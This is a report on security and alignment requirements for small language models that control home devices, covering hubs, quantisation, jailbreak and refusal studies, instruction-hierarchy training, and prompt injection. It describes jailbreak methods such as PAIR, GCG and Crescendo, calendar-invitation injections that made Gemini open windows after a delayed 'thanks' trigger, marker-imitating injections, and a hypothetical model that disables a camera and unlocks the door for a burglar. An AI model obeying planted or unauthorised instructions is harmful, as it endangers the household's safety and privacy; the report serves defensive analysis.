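# Security and alignment requirements for small on-device language models that act for a household

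## What is a household language-model agent, and what would count as a guarantee?

A household language-model agent is a language model and the software around it, which together read requests and data from a home and send commands to its appliances. The model only reads and produces text, generating one word or word fragment (a token) at a time. Ordinary software treats some of that text as commands and carries them out, for example by turning on a light.

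According to Zhou's (2026) review of home systems, *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services*, mainstream voice assistants upload speech and context to a large remote model, which works out a response and sends it back to the device. A small language model can now do much of the same work on a machine inside the house. Writers disagree about what counts as small. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of such models in a phone app, puts the usual limit at 3 billion parameters. A limit of about 10 billion suits the home better, because people also run models of 4 and 8 billion parameters there.

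In an example home, a 4-billion-parameter model runs on the hub, the computer that links it to the appliances and passes on commands. The hub controls lights, a boiler, a front-door lock, an oven, a camera and a speaker with a microphone. Two adults and a child live there, and a cleaner comes once a week. The adults are the owners, meaning the people whose interests the agent serves and who may set its rules. The child and the cleaner also talk to the agent, and the cleaner needs it to get in, but neither may set its rules.

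### From the microphone to the boiler

One of the adults comes in, says the wake word, and adds, "It's freezing in here, put it up to 20." Home Assistant, an open-source program that many hobbyists use as their hub software, handles this request in four stages. Its *Assist pipelines* documentation lists them as wake-word detection, speech to text, intent recognition and text to speech.

The system first listens for a wake word, and where it does this matters for privacy. In early versions, the microphone device had to stream audio to the hub all day so that the hub could detect the word. A later detector runs on the microphone device itself, so the constant stream is no longer necessary (Home Assistant, *Voice Chapter 8*, 2024). A speech recogniser on the hub then turns the spoken command into text. This step was very slow on small computers not long ago. Home Assistant's *Year of the Voice*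 (2023) reported about 7 seconds per command on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, and under a second on an ordinary desktop processor.

By default, Home Assistant first checks the text against a fixed list of command patterns and sends it to the language model only if none match, according to Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025). For example, it handles "Turn on the kitchen light" without the model but passes on "It's freezing in here." The model therefore gets the vague and awkward requests, which are also the ones it is most likely to get wrong.

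For those requests the hub assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the devices in the home, and the words the adult spoke. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt that Wactorz, an open-source home-automation system, uses for this step. It has 71 lines of instructions, followed by one line for each device in the building. Across a household and an office, the full prompt averaged 28,122 tokens, the length of a short book, though the request itself might be five words long.

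The model answers with a tool call, a structured command in a fixed format. In the Wactorz format, the answer for the example home would look like this:

```
[{"domain": "climate", "service": "set_temperature",
  "entity_id": "climate.boiler",
  "service_data": {"temperature": 20}}]
```

Before the house can warm up, ordinary software still has to read the command, check that "climate.boiler" exists and accepts a temperature, and send the instruction to the boiler over the home network (through a common device language such as Matter or MQTT).

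That check catches malformed answers, and small models produce many of them. *Less Is More* lists answers cut off halfway, field names translated into another language, and stray formatting around the command. It also lists a worse error, a valid command with the wrong values. Kasnesis and colleagues counted similar errors when they asked nine models to operate devices that the building did not have. Of the 70 commands the models produced, 53 named a real device other than the one requested, so a check on names would have accepted them.

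The last step is confirmation, which can mean two things. The agent may ask beforehand whether it should go ahead, or the speaker may announce afterwards that the heating is set to 20. Only asking beforehand gives the adult a chance to stop a mistake. The announcement is also generated text, so it can be false. When Kasnesis and colleagues ran Wactorz on a live installation, a human judge therefore checked separately whether the requested effect had happened and whether the reply contained any false claims.

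### Fitting the model into the hub

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the hub has to hold all of them in memory to produce an answer. The sum is simple:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly release models with 16 bits per parameter. At that size, a model with four billion parameters takes 8 GB, which is a lot for a small hub. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead reduces this to about 2 GB. Actual memory use is somewhat higher because the software also stores scaling factors and needs working memory for the prompt.

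Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer bits by rounding them. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software groups the parameters into small blocks and keeps a scaling factor for each block to fit those values to its range. Some precision is still lost. Zhou describes a prototype for Home Assistant that stayed accurate at 16 and 8 bits but was noticeably worse at choosing the right device service at 4 bits. Other models may lose less accuracy. Kasnesis and colleagues compared Gemma 4 models, which Google trained with quantisation in mind, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which were quantised only after training. The Gemma models mostly did better at similar sizes, but the comparison cannot show whether the training method was the reason.

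Home Assistant is the clearest 2026 example of a product that works this way. It connects to Ollama, a program that runs models on a computer in the home, and the default model in Home Assistant's *Ollama* documentation is a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Home Assistant also sells a microphone-and-speaker unit to go with it. The documentation advises people who experiment with local models to give them access to fewer than 25 devices and sensors, and it sets the default prompt size at 8,192 tokens. The average Wactorz prompt is more than three times that size.

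openHAB, another open-source hub program, added a language-model chat in version 5.2. In the forum thread *Revisiting local LLM-powered Voice Assistants in 2026?*, a user named Marcel was still asking when it would support a type of connection that would include Ollama. *Homebot* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that people can install at home. It detects its wake word locally and handles voice and chat messages with the same software.

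How well a 4-billion-parameter model can act for a household depends heavily on which model it is. Kasnesis and colleagues gave each model 116 requests and counted an answer as correct only if it contained exactly the right set of actions. Gemma 4 E4B got 81.9% right and Qwen3.5 4B got 50.9%. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 reached 95.7%, against 99.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, a large hosted model. Qwen3.5 4B failed mostly by returning an empty list of actions, which it did for 56 of the 77 requests it should have carried out. The tests ran on a machine with 128 GB of memory rather than a household hub, so the figures measure the models' accuracy but not how quickly they would run in a home.

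### Fully local systems, and systems with cloud fallback

*AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) is a useful case because it runs on cheap hardware. It uses Llama 3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta, on a type of machine that costs about £200 to £300, and no request leaves the house. The model first classifies each typed command as direct ("Turn on the bedroom light"), indirect ("the room is too hot") or ambiguous ("I want to relax"). Direct commands get a short prompt. For the other two classes, the prompt asks for a draft of at most eight words before the command itself. Software then checks the result against a list of valid devices and settings and returns any mismatch to the model for correction. For ambiguous commands, the user sees the plan and approves it before any device is changed.

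AdaHome correctly handled 86.7% of 30 direct commands in a simulated home with 12 devices, taking about ten seconds per command. All its errors were failures to act. Lim and colleagues also rebuilt three earlier designs around the same small model. One of these, Harmony, reasons at length before every action. This made the model worse at direct commands, and it activated something unrequested on 37.8% of them.

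The sorting step deserves more concern than Lim and colleagues give it, because it put only 75.6% of commands in the right class. They treat this mainly as a matter of speed, since most misclassified commands still led to the right action, but they also note that misclassification can affect whether the system asks for confirmation. Their list of direct commands includes "unlock the front door", which the design as described would run without asking. Confirmation hardly matters for a lamp, but the lock is the main reason to have it in the example home. The accuracy tests ran with user feedback switched off, so they did not measure how many mistakes confirmation would have caught.

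AdaHome also keeps a memory of what the household approved before. For a new request it looks up similar past ones and gives each a weight:

w = S³ × e^(−0.1t)

S is the similarity in meaning, from the search over past requests, and t is the age in days. The probability that a device should be on is the weighted average of the outcomes of those requests. Suppose somebody asks for "movie night". Yesterday a request with similarity 0.9 ended with the light off, which gives a weight of 0.66. Two weeks ago an identical request ended with the light on, which gives a weight of 0.25. The probability that the light should be on is 0.25 ÷ 0.91, or about 0.27, so off is more likely. The memory handles only on and off, not temperatures. It also keeps a record of the household's habits on a machine in the home.

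HomeLLaMA instead uses cloud fallback, in which the agent sends a request to a remote model when the local one cannot handle it. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4, a large model from OpenAI, to generate about 14,000 examples that match household requests with relevant devices, then trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on them. The user can accept, amend or reject the local model's plan. If the user rejects it, the agent asks for permission to consult the cloud model.

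If the user agrees, the local model rewrites the request without personal details and invents unrelated requests as decoys. It shuffles the requests and sends them all. The cloud model answers each one, and the software at home picks out the answer to the real request. The device list and the user's profile stay local.

Even routine requests to a home agent can reveal a household's habits. Huang and colleagues give the example of somebody who asks at 9 pm for a cool living room and the television, and at 10 pm for locked doors and a comfortable bedroom. From those two requests, a provider can work out when the household watches television and when it goes to bed. They tested the decoys by asking GPT-4 to guess the real request in each batch. Its success rate was far below the 100% that an unprotected request would give, and it fell as the number of decoys rose. With 19 decoys, a blind guess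 succeeds one time in 20. They concede that a purpose-built classifier might do better than a prompted GPT-4. Decoys also don't hide that somebody in the house was awake and talking to the agent at 10 pm.

Huang and colleagues calculated a plan's quality score by subtracting the number of irrelevant devices from the number that people had marked as relevant, then dividing by the total number of devices in the plan. If p is the share of relevant devices, the score equals 2p − 1. HomeLLaMA's score of 0.51 on 100 test commands therefore means that about three quarters of the devices it named were relevant. The score does not penalize a plan for leaving out relevant devices. The paper also does not cover translating the plan into commands that an appliance can execute.

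A system sold as "local" may still send requests outside the house. Home Assistant's *llama.cpp* connection, for example, accepts either a model server in the house or a remote one. Zhou distinguishes a fully offline system, which has no outside connection, from a "local-first" one, which works at home by default and calls out only with the user's authorisation and a record of the call. An owner who wants to know which kind they have can check where requests go when the local model fails.

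### Who else would like to steer it

A third party is anyone other than the owner who might gain from steering the agent, and need not be malicious. A utility that turns the boiler down at six in the evening may be helping the adults if they signed up for a cheaper tariff and can opt out, but it is steering the agent against them if they never agreed.

| Third party | What it might want from the agent | What it would gain | Does local running alone stop it? |
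|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar | An open door, or word that the house is empty | Entry without force | No |
| Former resident | Continued access to camera, lock and heating | Surveillance or control of the people inside | No |
| Cloud model provider | Requests with plenty of context | A record of daily routines | Yes, if there is no fallback |
| Hub maker | Usage data, and a preference for its own paid services | Product data and subscriptions | Partly; updates still come from the maker |
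| Appliance maker | Data on use, and orders for its own supplies | Sales and repair contracts | No, if the oven has its own connection |
| Advertiser or shop | A brand name in the speaker's answers | Sales | Partly; it loses the uploaded voice history |
| Utility | Less heating at peak hours | Cheaper supply | No |
| Supplier of the model file | Behaviour that appears only on a chosen signal | Control after installation | No |
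| Police or a party in a lawsuit | Camera footage and lock records | Evidence | Partly; fewer copies sit with companies |

Running the model locally removes the routine upload of requests and device states, along with the provider's stored copy and the chance to intercept the data in transit. The agent also keeps working when the internet connection drops.

Local deployment does much less to protect control of the agent. Zhou writes that it is "not inherently safer" and points to configuration errors, misuse of permissions and attacks on the software tools that the model calls. The Ollama setup shows how a configuration error could arise. Home Assistant asks the owner to make the model server reachable over the home network, and the owner can leave the password field empty if the server does not require a password. A cheap camera on the same network could then send prompts to the model. Outsiders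 can also reach the model without breaking into anything, by planting instructions in text, sound or images that it will process (prompt injection).

### Four kinds of guarantee

Suppose the adults want to rely on the claim that the agent will not open the front door unless one of them wants it open. A claim like this becomes a guarantee when something supports it, and it can have four kinds of support.

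Software or hardware outside the model can enforce a guarantee. With the device-control tools in Home Assistant, the model can reach only the devices that the owner has exposed to it. If the adults leave the door lock off that list, those tools can't operate it, even if someone fools the model. This guarantee depends on the code and configuration being correct. Home Assistant also offers another set of tools that can reach everything in the home, although only administrators can use them, and not through voice devices.

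A rule in the prompt does not belong in this class, even when it appears to. The Wactorz prompt forbids the model from substituting one device for another and adds that "Acting on the wrong device is far worse than doing nothing." Gemma 4 E2B, one of the models given this prompt, still issued commands on 87.2% of requests for devices the building did not have.

Cryptography can attest to a fact, usually the identity of a device or program. The lock in the example home could hold a secret key installed at the factory. The hub sends the lock a random number, the lock signs it with the key, and the hub checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. This gives the hub good evidence that it is talking to a genuine lock and not to a laptop in the street. A similar exchange can show which software the hub is running. Neither exchange shows that a genuine lock, program or language model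 behaves well.

Testing gives a measured error rate, such as the 87.2% above, but the rate is only as informative as the test. In the same experiment, Qwen3.5 0.8B never operated a wrong device because it returned an empty list to every request, including the ones it should have obeyed. An owner therefore needs to know both how often the model acts when it should and how often it acts when it should not. Kasnesis and colleagues used 39 impossible requests. A model that passed all 39 could still have a true failure rate of about 7%, since at that rate it would have a one-in-twenty chance of passing them all. That rate would be annoying for a lamp and unacceptable for a lock. The estimate also assumes that the household's requests resemble those in the test, and a burglar's requests will not.

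Finally, somebody can promise it, in a contract or under a law. The maker of the lock might agree in its terms of sale never to open the door remotely without the owner's consent. Public pledges are weaker. The Open Home Foundation, which is behind Home Assistant, says in the same 2025 Home Assistant post that it has no investors and is "not beholden to anyone but our users". This is reassuring about the foundation's incentives, but it creates no duty that a household could enforce in court. Even a contract would not stop the lock from opening, though it would give the adults a claim afterwards if they found out and could show what happened.

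## Does safety training hold in a small model?

Developers train a small language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This gives it grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but no particular tendency to obey anyone. Many developers then use distillation, in which the small model learns to imitate answers written by a larger one. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on requests paired with good answers, some of which are refusals. Preference training uses two answers to the same request and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The studies below usually do this with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

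For a household agent, alignment means that the model follows the owner's instructions, ignores instructions from anyone without the authority to give them, stays within the task, and admits doubt when a request is unclear. Researchers mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as explaining how to build a bomb. Most of the evidence on small models comes from such tests, so it applies only partly to household agents.

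### Fifty-nine small models under attack

A jailbreak is a prompt that a model's own user writes to get it to do something it was trained to refuse. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 12 jailbreak methods on 59 models with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. They used 70 questions, five for each of 14 risk categories such as fraud, malware and physical harm.

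One of the 12 methods is to ask the question directly. Among the others, PAIR has a second language model keep rewriting the question until the target answers. GCG uses the target's internals to compute a nearly meaningless string of text that gets it to answer. Crescendo starts a harmless conversation and steers it towards the goal over several turns. The attack success rate is the share of answers that a classifier judged harmful.

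In 61.0% of the models, the average success rate across the methods was above 40%, and 37.3% of the models answered over half of the harmful questions when asked plainly. Models of similar size differed widely. StableLM-2-1.6B-Chat answered 75.7% of the plain questions, while Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct answered 10%. Qwen3-4B, which matches the family and size of Home Assistant's default model, answered 22.9% when asked plainly and 72.9% under the PAIR attack. Llama 3.2-3B, the model AdaHome uses, answered 27.1% when asked plainly and 72.9% under PAIR.

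Size explained very little of this. The correlation between parameter count and average attack success rate was +0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Larger models did worse against two attacks that use long, elaborate prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to comprehension, since a complicated trick works only if the model understands it. MobiLlama-0.5B answered 52.9% of plain harmful questions but only 1.4% under Crescendo, because it lost track of the conversation. Such resistance may disappear if a maker switches to a more capable model.

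Training made more difference. MiniCPM-2B answered 18.6% of the plain questions after supervised fine-tuning and 45.7% after a further round of DPO. In most of the pairs Wang and colleagues compared, the version with DPO was 10 to 40% easier to attack. These versions often refused at first and then complied. The likely reason is that the preference examples rewarded helpfulness and contained too few refusals. That is a fault in the examples rather than in DPO, which other researchers use to make models follow their rules more closely.

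Distillation shows the same dependence on examples. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned from a large model's reasoning, and the attacks succeeded 28.9% of the time on average. Two other models of the same size learned from the same family of teachers, but with examples of reasoning about safety, and their averages were 6.7% and 1.6%. So 1.5 billion parameters are enough to learn refusal. (A model that refuses nearly everything would also score low, though.)

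Wang and colleagues also tested five defences. Four work on the prompt, and the fifth, R2D2, retrains the model. They tried R2D2 on only three models, all of them weak to begin with.

| Defence | What it does | Where it helped | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Blocks prompts containing a stretch of improbable text | Cut GCG to almost nothing | No real effect on PAIR, whose prompts read naturally |
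| Llama Guard 3-1B | Screens prompts with a second small model | Roughly halved most attacks | Cut one elaborate attack by only 2% |
| Retokenization | Splits words into unusual pieces to break up the attack | Brought most attacks down to about 20% | Garbled ordinary meaning: one model read "identity theft" as "identify the ft" |
| Self-Reminder | Adds reminders to behave safely | Helped models that were already fairly robust | Did little for weak models |
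| R2D2 | Trains the model on a changing pool of jailbreaks | Cut the average from 58% to 10% | Crescendo worked almost as well as before |

Retokenization would be a poor choice for a hub because the model has to get room names right. A separate guard model is more practical. At 4 bits per parameter, one with a billion parameters adds about half a gigabyte. But guard models are trained to detect harmful content, so they can miss a dangerous command like "unlock the front door," which contains none.

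### What carries over to the home

Wang and colleagues excluded tool use from their tests, so they measured only what the models wrote, not what any appliance did. They warn that a jailbreak on a phone could compromise the whole device. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

These experiments also left out attacks by outsiders who plant instructions in something the model reads. Such attacks threaten a household more than jailbreaks, in which the user attacks the model, because an adult who jailbreaks the family's own hub gains little beyond what the settings page already allows.

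Some users in the example home, however, are not owners. A child who keeps rephrasing a request to turn on the oven is doing by hand what PAIR does automatically. The figures still don't transfer directly to this case, because safety training teaches a model to recognise harmful content, and the sentence "Turn on the oven" is harmless. The request is a problem because a seven-year-old made it, so a model could refuse all 70 test questions and still obey the child.

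The results are still relevant to choosing a household model. Two models of the same size can behave completely differently, and one extra round of training can undo an earlier one, so a maker can't infer much from a parameter count or from tests on an earlier version of the same model. The results also give a reason to doubt any rule tested only against polite, direct requests. They don't include an estimate of how often a household agent would open a door for the wrong person.

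### Compressed copies

The model on a hub is usually a compressed copy of the one its developer tested. Published results conflict on how quantisation affects refusals. Wang and colleagues found that it helped slightly. In the Qwen2.5 series, a 4-bit method called AWQ reduced attack success by 15.9%. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format and found severe losses. Refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points in seven of the 11 copies made with AWQ or a similar method, GPTQ, with the largest drop in Llama 3.2-1B under GPTQ. The quality of those seven copies' text held steady or improved, so a check of text quality alone would have missed the problem.

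Yet Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format for the widely used llama.cpp software, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 percentage points in all six of Kadadekar's models. The number of bits therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave 100 harmful prompts to several models before and after compression. In the three models under 4 billion parameters, the 4-bit copies answered 5, 4 and 10 prompts that the originals had refused, but they also refused a total of 29 that the originals had answered. The net change was therefore toward refusal, although Li and colleagues read the results as a systematic weakening. Their detector was also crude, since it counted any reply containing a word such as "dangerous" or "illegal" as a refusal, even if the reply was a full answer with a warning.

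The most careful of these experiments, Kaya's (2026) *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, partly explains the disagreement. It first measured how much answers change from noise alone. Even 8-bit copies, which are nearly identical to the originals, got a different verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts, but the changes cancelled out, leaving the overall rate about the same. Individual changes like those Li and colleagues counted are therefore weak evidence.

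Kaya found that compression to 4 bits caused significant shifts in two models, in opposite directions. Llama 3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts before compression and 34.8% after. But it also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak more often, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. When the software wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply for Qwen2.5-3B, the model continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time after compression, up from 18.0% before. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test.

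Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. If W stands for the original weights and E for the rounding error, the compressed model is W + E. Kaya built variants of the form W + aE:

- with a = ½, Llama was already 5.8 points less compliant, although a standard check of its text predictions showed almost no change;
- with a = −1, which reverses the error, both models tended to shift the opposite way;
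- with the errors shuffled or replaced by random noise, the shifts averaged close to zero.

The effect of compression on safety therefore depends on the rounding errors in each file, so two people can compress the same model with the same method and get different behaviour. This may be why the refusal rate of Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2-3B fell by 21 points while Kaya's copy became slightly harder to jailbreak, though the two also used different prompts. Compression has little effect on safety in some bigger models. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that the share of safe answers moved by less than 3 points under AWQ in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

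Kaya advises a hub maker to use 8 bits per weight where memory allows. The 4-billion-parameter model in the example home would then need about 4 GB instead of 2. A maker that uses fewer bits has to test the exact file it ships. All of these tests counted refusals or harmful answers, so they don't show whether compression also weakens obedience to the owner's rules.

### Harmless lessons with side effects

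A maker may also fine-tune the model on household commands, as Huang and colleagues did for HomeLLaMA. Such training can weaken refusals even when none of the data is harmful. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially reduced safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful examples did.

The choice of training examples matters as well. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when teaching a model to answer harmless requests it initially refused also makes it answer harmful ones. A household data set could easily contain harmless requests like these, such as "Kill the lights in the kids' room", which a cautious model might refuse before this training.

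Two other studies suggest that a model still recognises harmful requests after fine-tuning but no longer reliably refuses them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the internal step that turns a harmful request into a refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that refusal weakened while detection survived in models that take speech directly. If that is right, the damage should be repairable, but a maker has to rerun the safety tests after every round of training to detect it.

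### Whose instruction wins?

Owners usually give the model their rules in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's messages. Suppose the owners write "Never unlock the door for anyone but us", and the cleaner says "Unlock the door." The rule works only if the model gives the system prompt priority over the cleaner's request.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as a system prompt that demands one output format and a user who demands another. All eight followed either instruction at least 94% of the time when it was given alone. When the two conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%.

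A model might favour the system prompt only because it comes first, so Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both instructions in the user's message and compared the results. The difference shows how much authority the system prompt itself has. It was +0.45 for Gemma 4 31B, +0.19 for Gemma 4 E4B, and −0.03, or almost no effect, for Gemma 4 E2B. Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.29, so it followed an instruction less often when the instruction came from the system prompt. The two smaller Gemma models are among those that Kasnesis and colleagues tried on home commands.

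Conflicts over formatting are very different from conflicts over a door lock, and a model might follow the higher-ranking instruction more often when a lock is involved. Still, the result for Llama-3.1-8B is not limited to one test. *Control Illusion* (2025) also found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama obeyed the higher-ranking instruction in about 10% of conflicts. GPT-4o, a much larger hosted model of that time, did so in only 40.8%. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) adds that social cues such as claimed authority can strongly sway models that neglect the system prompt, so a household agent may accept a child's claim that a parent gave permission.

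### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can train a model to give some sources priority over others. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) use five levels: the platform's policy, the developer's system prompt, the individual user's settings, the user's message, and data or tool output. They mark the start and end of each level with special tokens and add a learned signal to every token to show its level. Then they train Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of answers, one that obeys the higher level and one that follows the lower.

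Their version of DPO treats some violations as worse than others. For each pair, the training loss is

loss = −log σ(β·Δr − δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a scaling constant. Δr measures how much more strongly the model now prefers the right answer than it did before this stage of training. The offset δ demands an extra margin, and it grows with the gap between the two levels and with the rank of the level that was overruled:

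δ = 0.3 × (j − i) × (4 − i)

The levels run from 0 for platform policy to 4 for tool output. Here, i is the level that should take priority, and j is the level that conflicts with it. When tool output conflicts with platform policy, δ is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8. When a user's message conflicts with the user settings, δ is 0.3 × 1 × 2 = 0.6. Bolliger and Jäger report better obedience than with standard DPO, and half as many needless refusals.

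This ranking suits a company that serves the public but fits a household badly. The adults' rules would naturally go in the user settings, two levels below the platform and just one level above what the cleaner says. The conflict that matters most to the household, between the adults' rules and the cleaner's requests, therefore gets one of the smallest margins. A household agent could use the same method but rank the owner higher.

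*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to reason about which instruction has priority before it answers. Half of the 7,192 training examples contain conflicting instructions, and a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. The table shows scores on the conflict portion of the IHEval benchmark.

| Model | Reasoning only | Also told that the system prompt wins | After training |
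|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

Stating the rule in the prompt greatly improved the largest model's results but barely changed those of the two smallest. *IHEval* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, also found no noticeable gain from stating the order of priority. A line in the prompt saying that the owner's rules come first is therefore close to useless for a hub-sized model. Training helps a great deal, but Qwen3-4B still scores only 57.2%, which is far too low for controlling a lock. The reasoning also takes time, and a small hub may already need ten seconds for a simple command.

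Another approach changes how the software picks each next token, without changing the model's weights. *IHDec* (2026) used this method to raise Qwen3-4B's score on the paper's own tests from 12.6% to 29.8%, which is still poor.

All of this depends on the surrounding software labelling text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to trust privileged text will trust whatever that software marks as privileged. If the hub pastes the title of a calendar invitation into the system prompt, the training makes the model trust text written by whoever wrote the invitation.

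### Does a model with a fixed list of commands need alignment?

An engineer might object that most of this doesn't matter if the hub accepts only 20 commands and discards everything else the model writes. A jailbroken model could then produce instructions for making malware, but no one would ever see them. On this view, the maker should put its effort into the command list and not worry much about the model's character.

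The objection is right for a hub that controls lamps and blinds, because the worst the model can do is annoy people. The 14 risk categories in the jailbreak study hardly apply, and restricting what the model can output takes much less work than safety training.

A list of allowed commands can fail to protect a household when some of the commands are safe separately but not together. Suppose the list lets the model read the motion sensors, switch the hall camera on and off, and lock and unlock the front door. The adults use all of these commands in an ordinary week. At eleven on a Tuesday morning, the model checks that nobody is moving, turns off the camera and unlocks the door. A burglar robs the house, and twenty minutes later the model locks the door and turns the camera back on. The model has used only commands on the list, and there is no sign of a break-in.

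The maker also cannot fix this by vetting sequences in advance one at a time. Twenty commands allow 20⁴, or 160,000, sequences of four, even without counting different times and temperatures. Many of these sequences are harmful only in some circumstances. Turning the heating off is sensible in May but dangerous in January with a baby in the house. Silencing an alarm is useful when somebody burns toast, but dangerous in the example Zheng and colleagues give, where a user asks for all fire alarms to be silenced at night so that he can sleep.

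A fixed list of actions removes the need for one kind of alignment, the refusal to write harmful text. The model still has to follow the owner and ignore other people, and the tests of conflicting instructions suggest that small models are bad at this. The maker can shorten the list further. Removing the lock from the list would have prevented the burglary, but the cleaner would then need a key.

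## Can outsiders give it orders through what it reads?

One of the adults asks the agent what is on this week. The hub fetches the calendar and pastes the event titles into the prompt. One title, written by a stranger, contains an order to unlock the front door. If the model obeys, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection without touching the hub.

The attack works because the model receives everything as one stream of tokens. Shaw (2026) points out in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* that nothing in the design separates a retrieved email from the user's own request in that stream. A conventional lock program keeps a visitor's name in one field and the command in another, so the door stays locked if a visitor gives the name "unlock". A language model has no such fields, so it has to infer which sentences are orders and who gave them from text that the attacker partly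 controls.

Hub software can put markers between the parts of a prompt, but an outsider can imitate them. *RIPA* (2026) fed planted text to language models through a robot's sensor inputs. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, resisted a blunt demand to override their instructions but were fully vulnerable when the planted text copied the prompt's layout, for example by starting a new line as if a new message had begun. Software can delete exact copies of its own markers, but not every phrase that looks like the end of a list of events.

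### Ways into the home

| Way in | Who can write there | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Email or message | Anyone who has the address | When an owner asks for a summary |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone whose invitations the calendar accepts | When an owner asks about the week |
| Web page | The site's operator, and sometimes its visitors | When the agent looks something up |
| Device name or description | The maker, or anyone allowed to rename the device | With every request, if the hub lists its devices |
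| Label or screen in a camera's view | Anyone who can put it there | When a model processes the image |

Planted instructions are already common on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 15,387 of them on 11,722 pages, and about 87% were invisible to a person viewing the page. Few would help someone rob a home. The largest group was meant to make any program that read the page produce garbage, and many others were meant to stop programs from reusing personal data or copyrighted text. Only 157 were attempts to issue commands, such as an order to delete a database.

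Device names get less attention than web pages, although they are part of the hub's standard prompt. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) prints an example in which they appear as ordinary text just before the user's request. A hostile calendar entry reaches the model only when somebody asks about the calendar, but a hostile device name is already in the prompt when the child asks for the light. A maker can't assume that a model that ignores hostile calendar titles will also ignore hostile device names. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) placed identical text in tool results and in tool descriptions, and the models' resistance differed between the two.

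Only a small pilot has tested this with cameras. For *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) filmed 17 household scenes, three of which included something resembling a command on a screen or from a television. (Television speech and overheard talk cause trouble even without an attacker, as a later section discusses.) A 30-billion-parameter vision model, given only the video and the proposed action, did not act in any of the scenes. That was correct in 14 of them, but the other three called for action, so the 14 correct results prove little. When the model received 64 or more frames at lower detail, it acted on one planted instruction that it had previously blocked.

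### The calendar invitation that opened the windows

The best-known attack on a real home used calendar invitations. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistant on their own accounts. They sent an invitation with instructions in its title, then asked Gemini about upcoming events. When they later thanked Gemini, it opened the apartment's windows. Other invitations made it switch on the boiler or the lights.

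The delay got the attack past one of Gemini's safeguards. A central model plans the work and hands tasks to separate agents for the calendar, the home and so on. Only the central model may start an agent, so the calendar agent couldn't operate the boiler. But it returned the event titles to the central model, including planted text that told the model to wait for an everyday word such as "thanks". When the word came, the central model called the home agent as if the user had asked for it, and the user saw nothing to connect the boiler with the earlier invitation.

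Nassi and colleagues rated each attack for four kinds of impact. The overall risk combines the worst of the four with the attack's likelihood.

| Action | Operational | Financial | Safety | Privacy | Overall risk | Risk after proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the windows | Minor | Negligible | Severe | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Switch on the boiler | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Negligible | High | Low |
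| Switch on the lights | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Negligible | High | Low |

"Invitation Is All You Need" rates the operational impact as minor because a resident can easily close a window or turn off a boiler. That is fair if somebody is home, but the appliance attacks went through Gemini's mobile app, so the user whose "thanks" triggers one might be in another city. The severe safety rating reflects dangers such as a burglar who could climb in through the open window.

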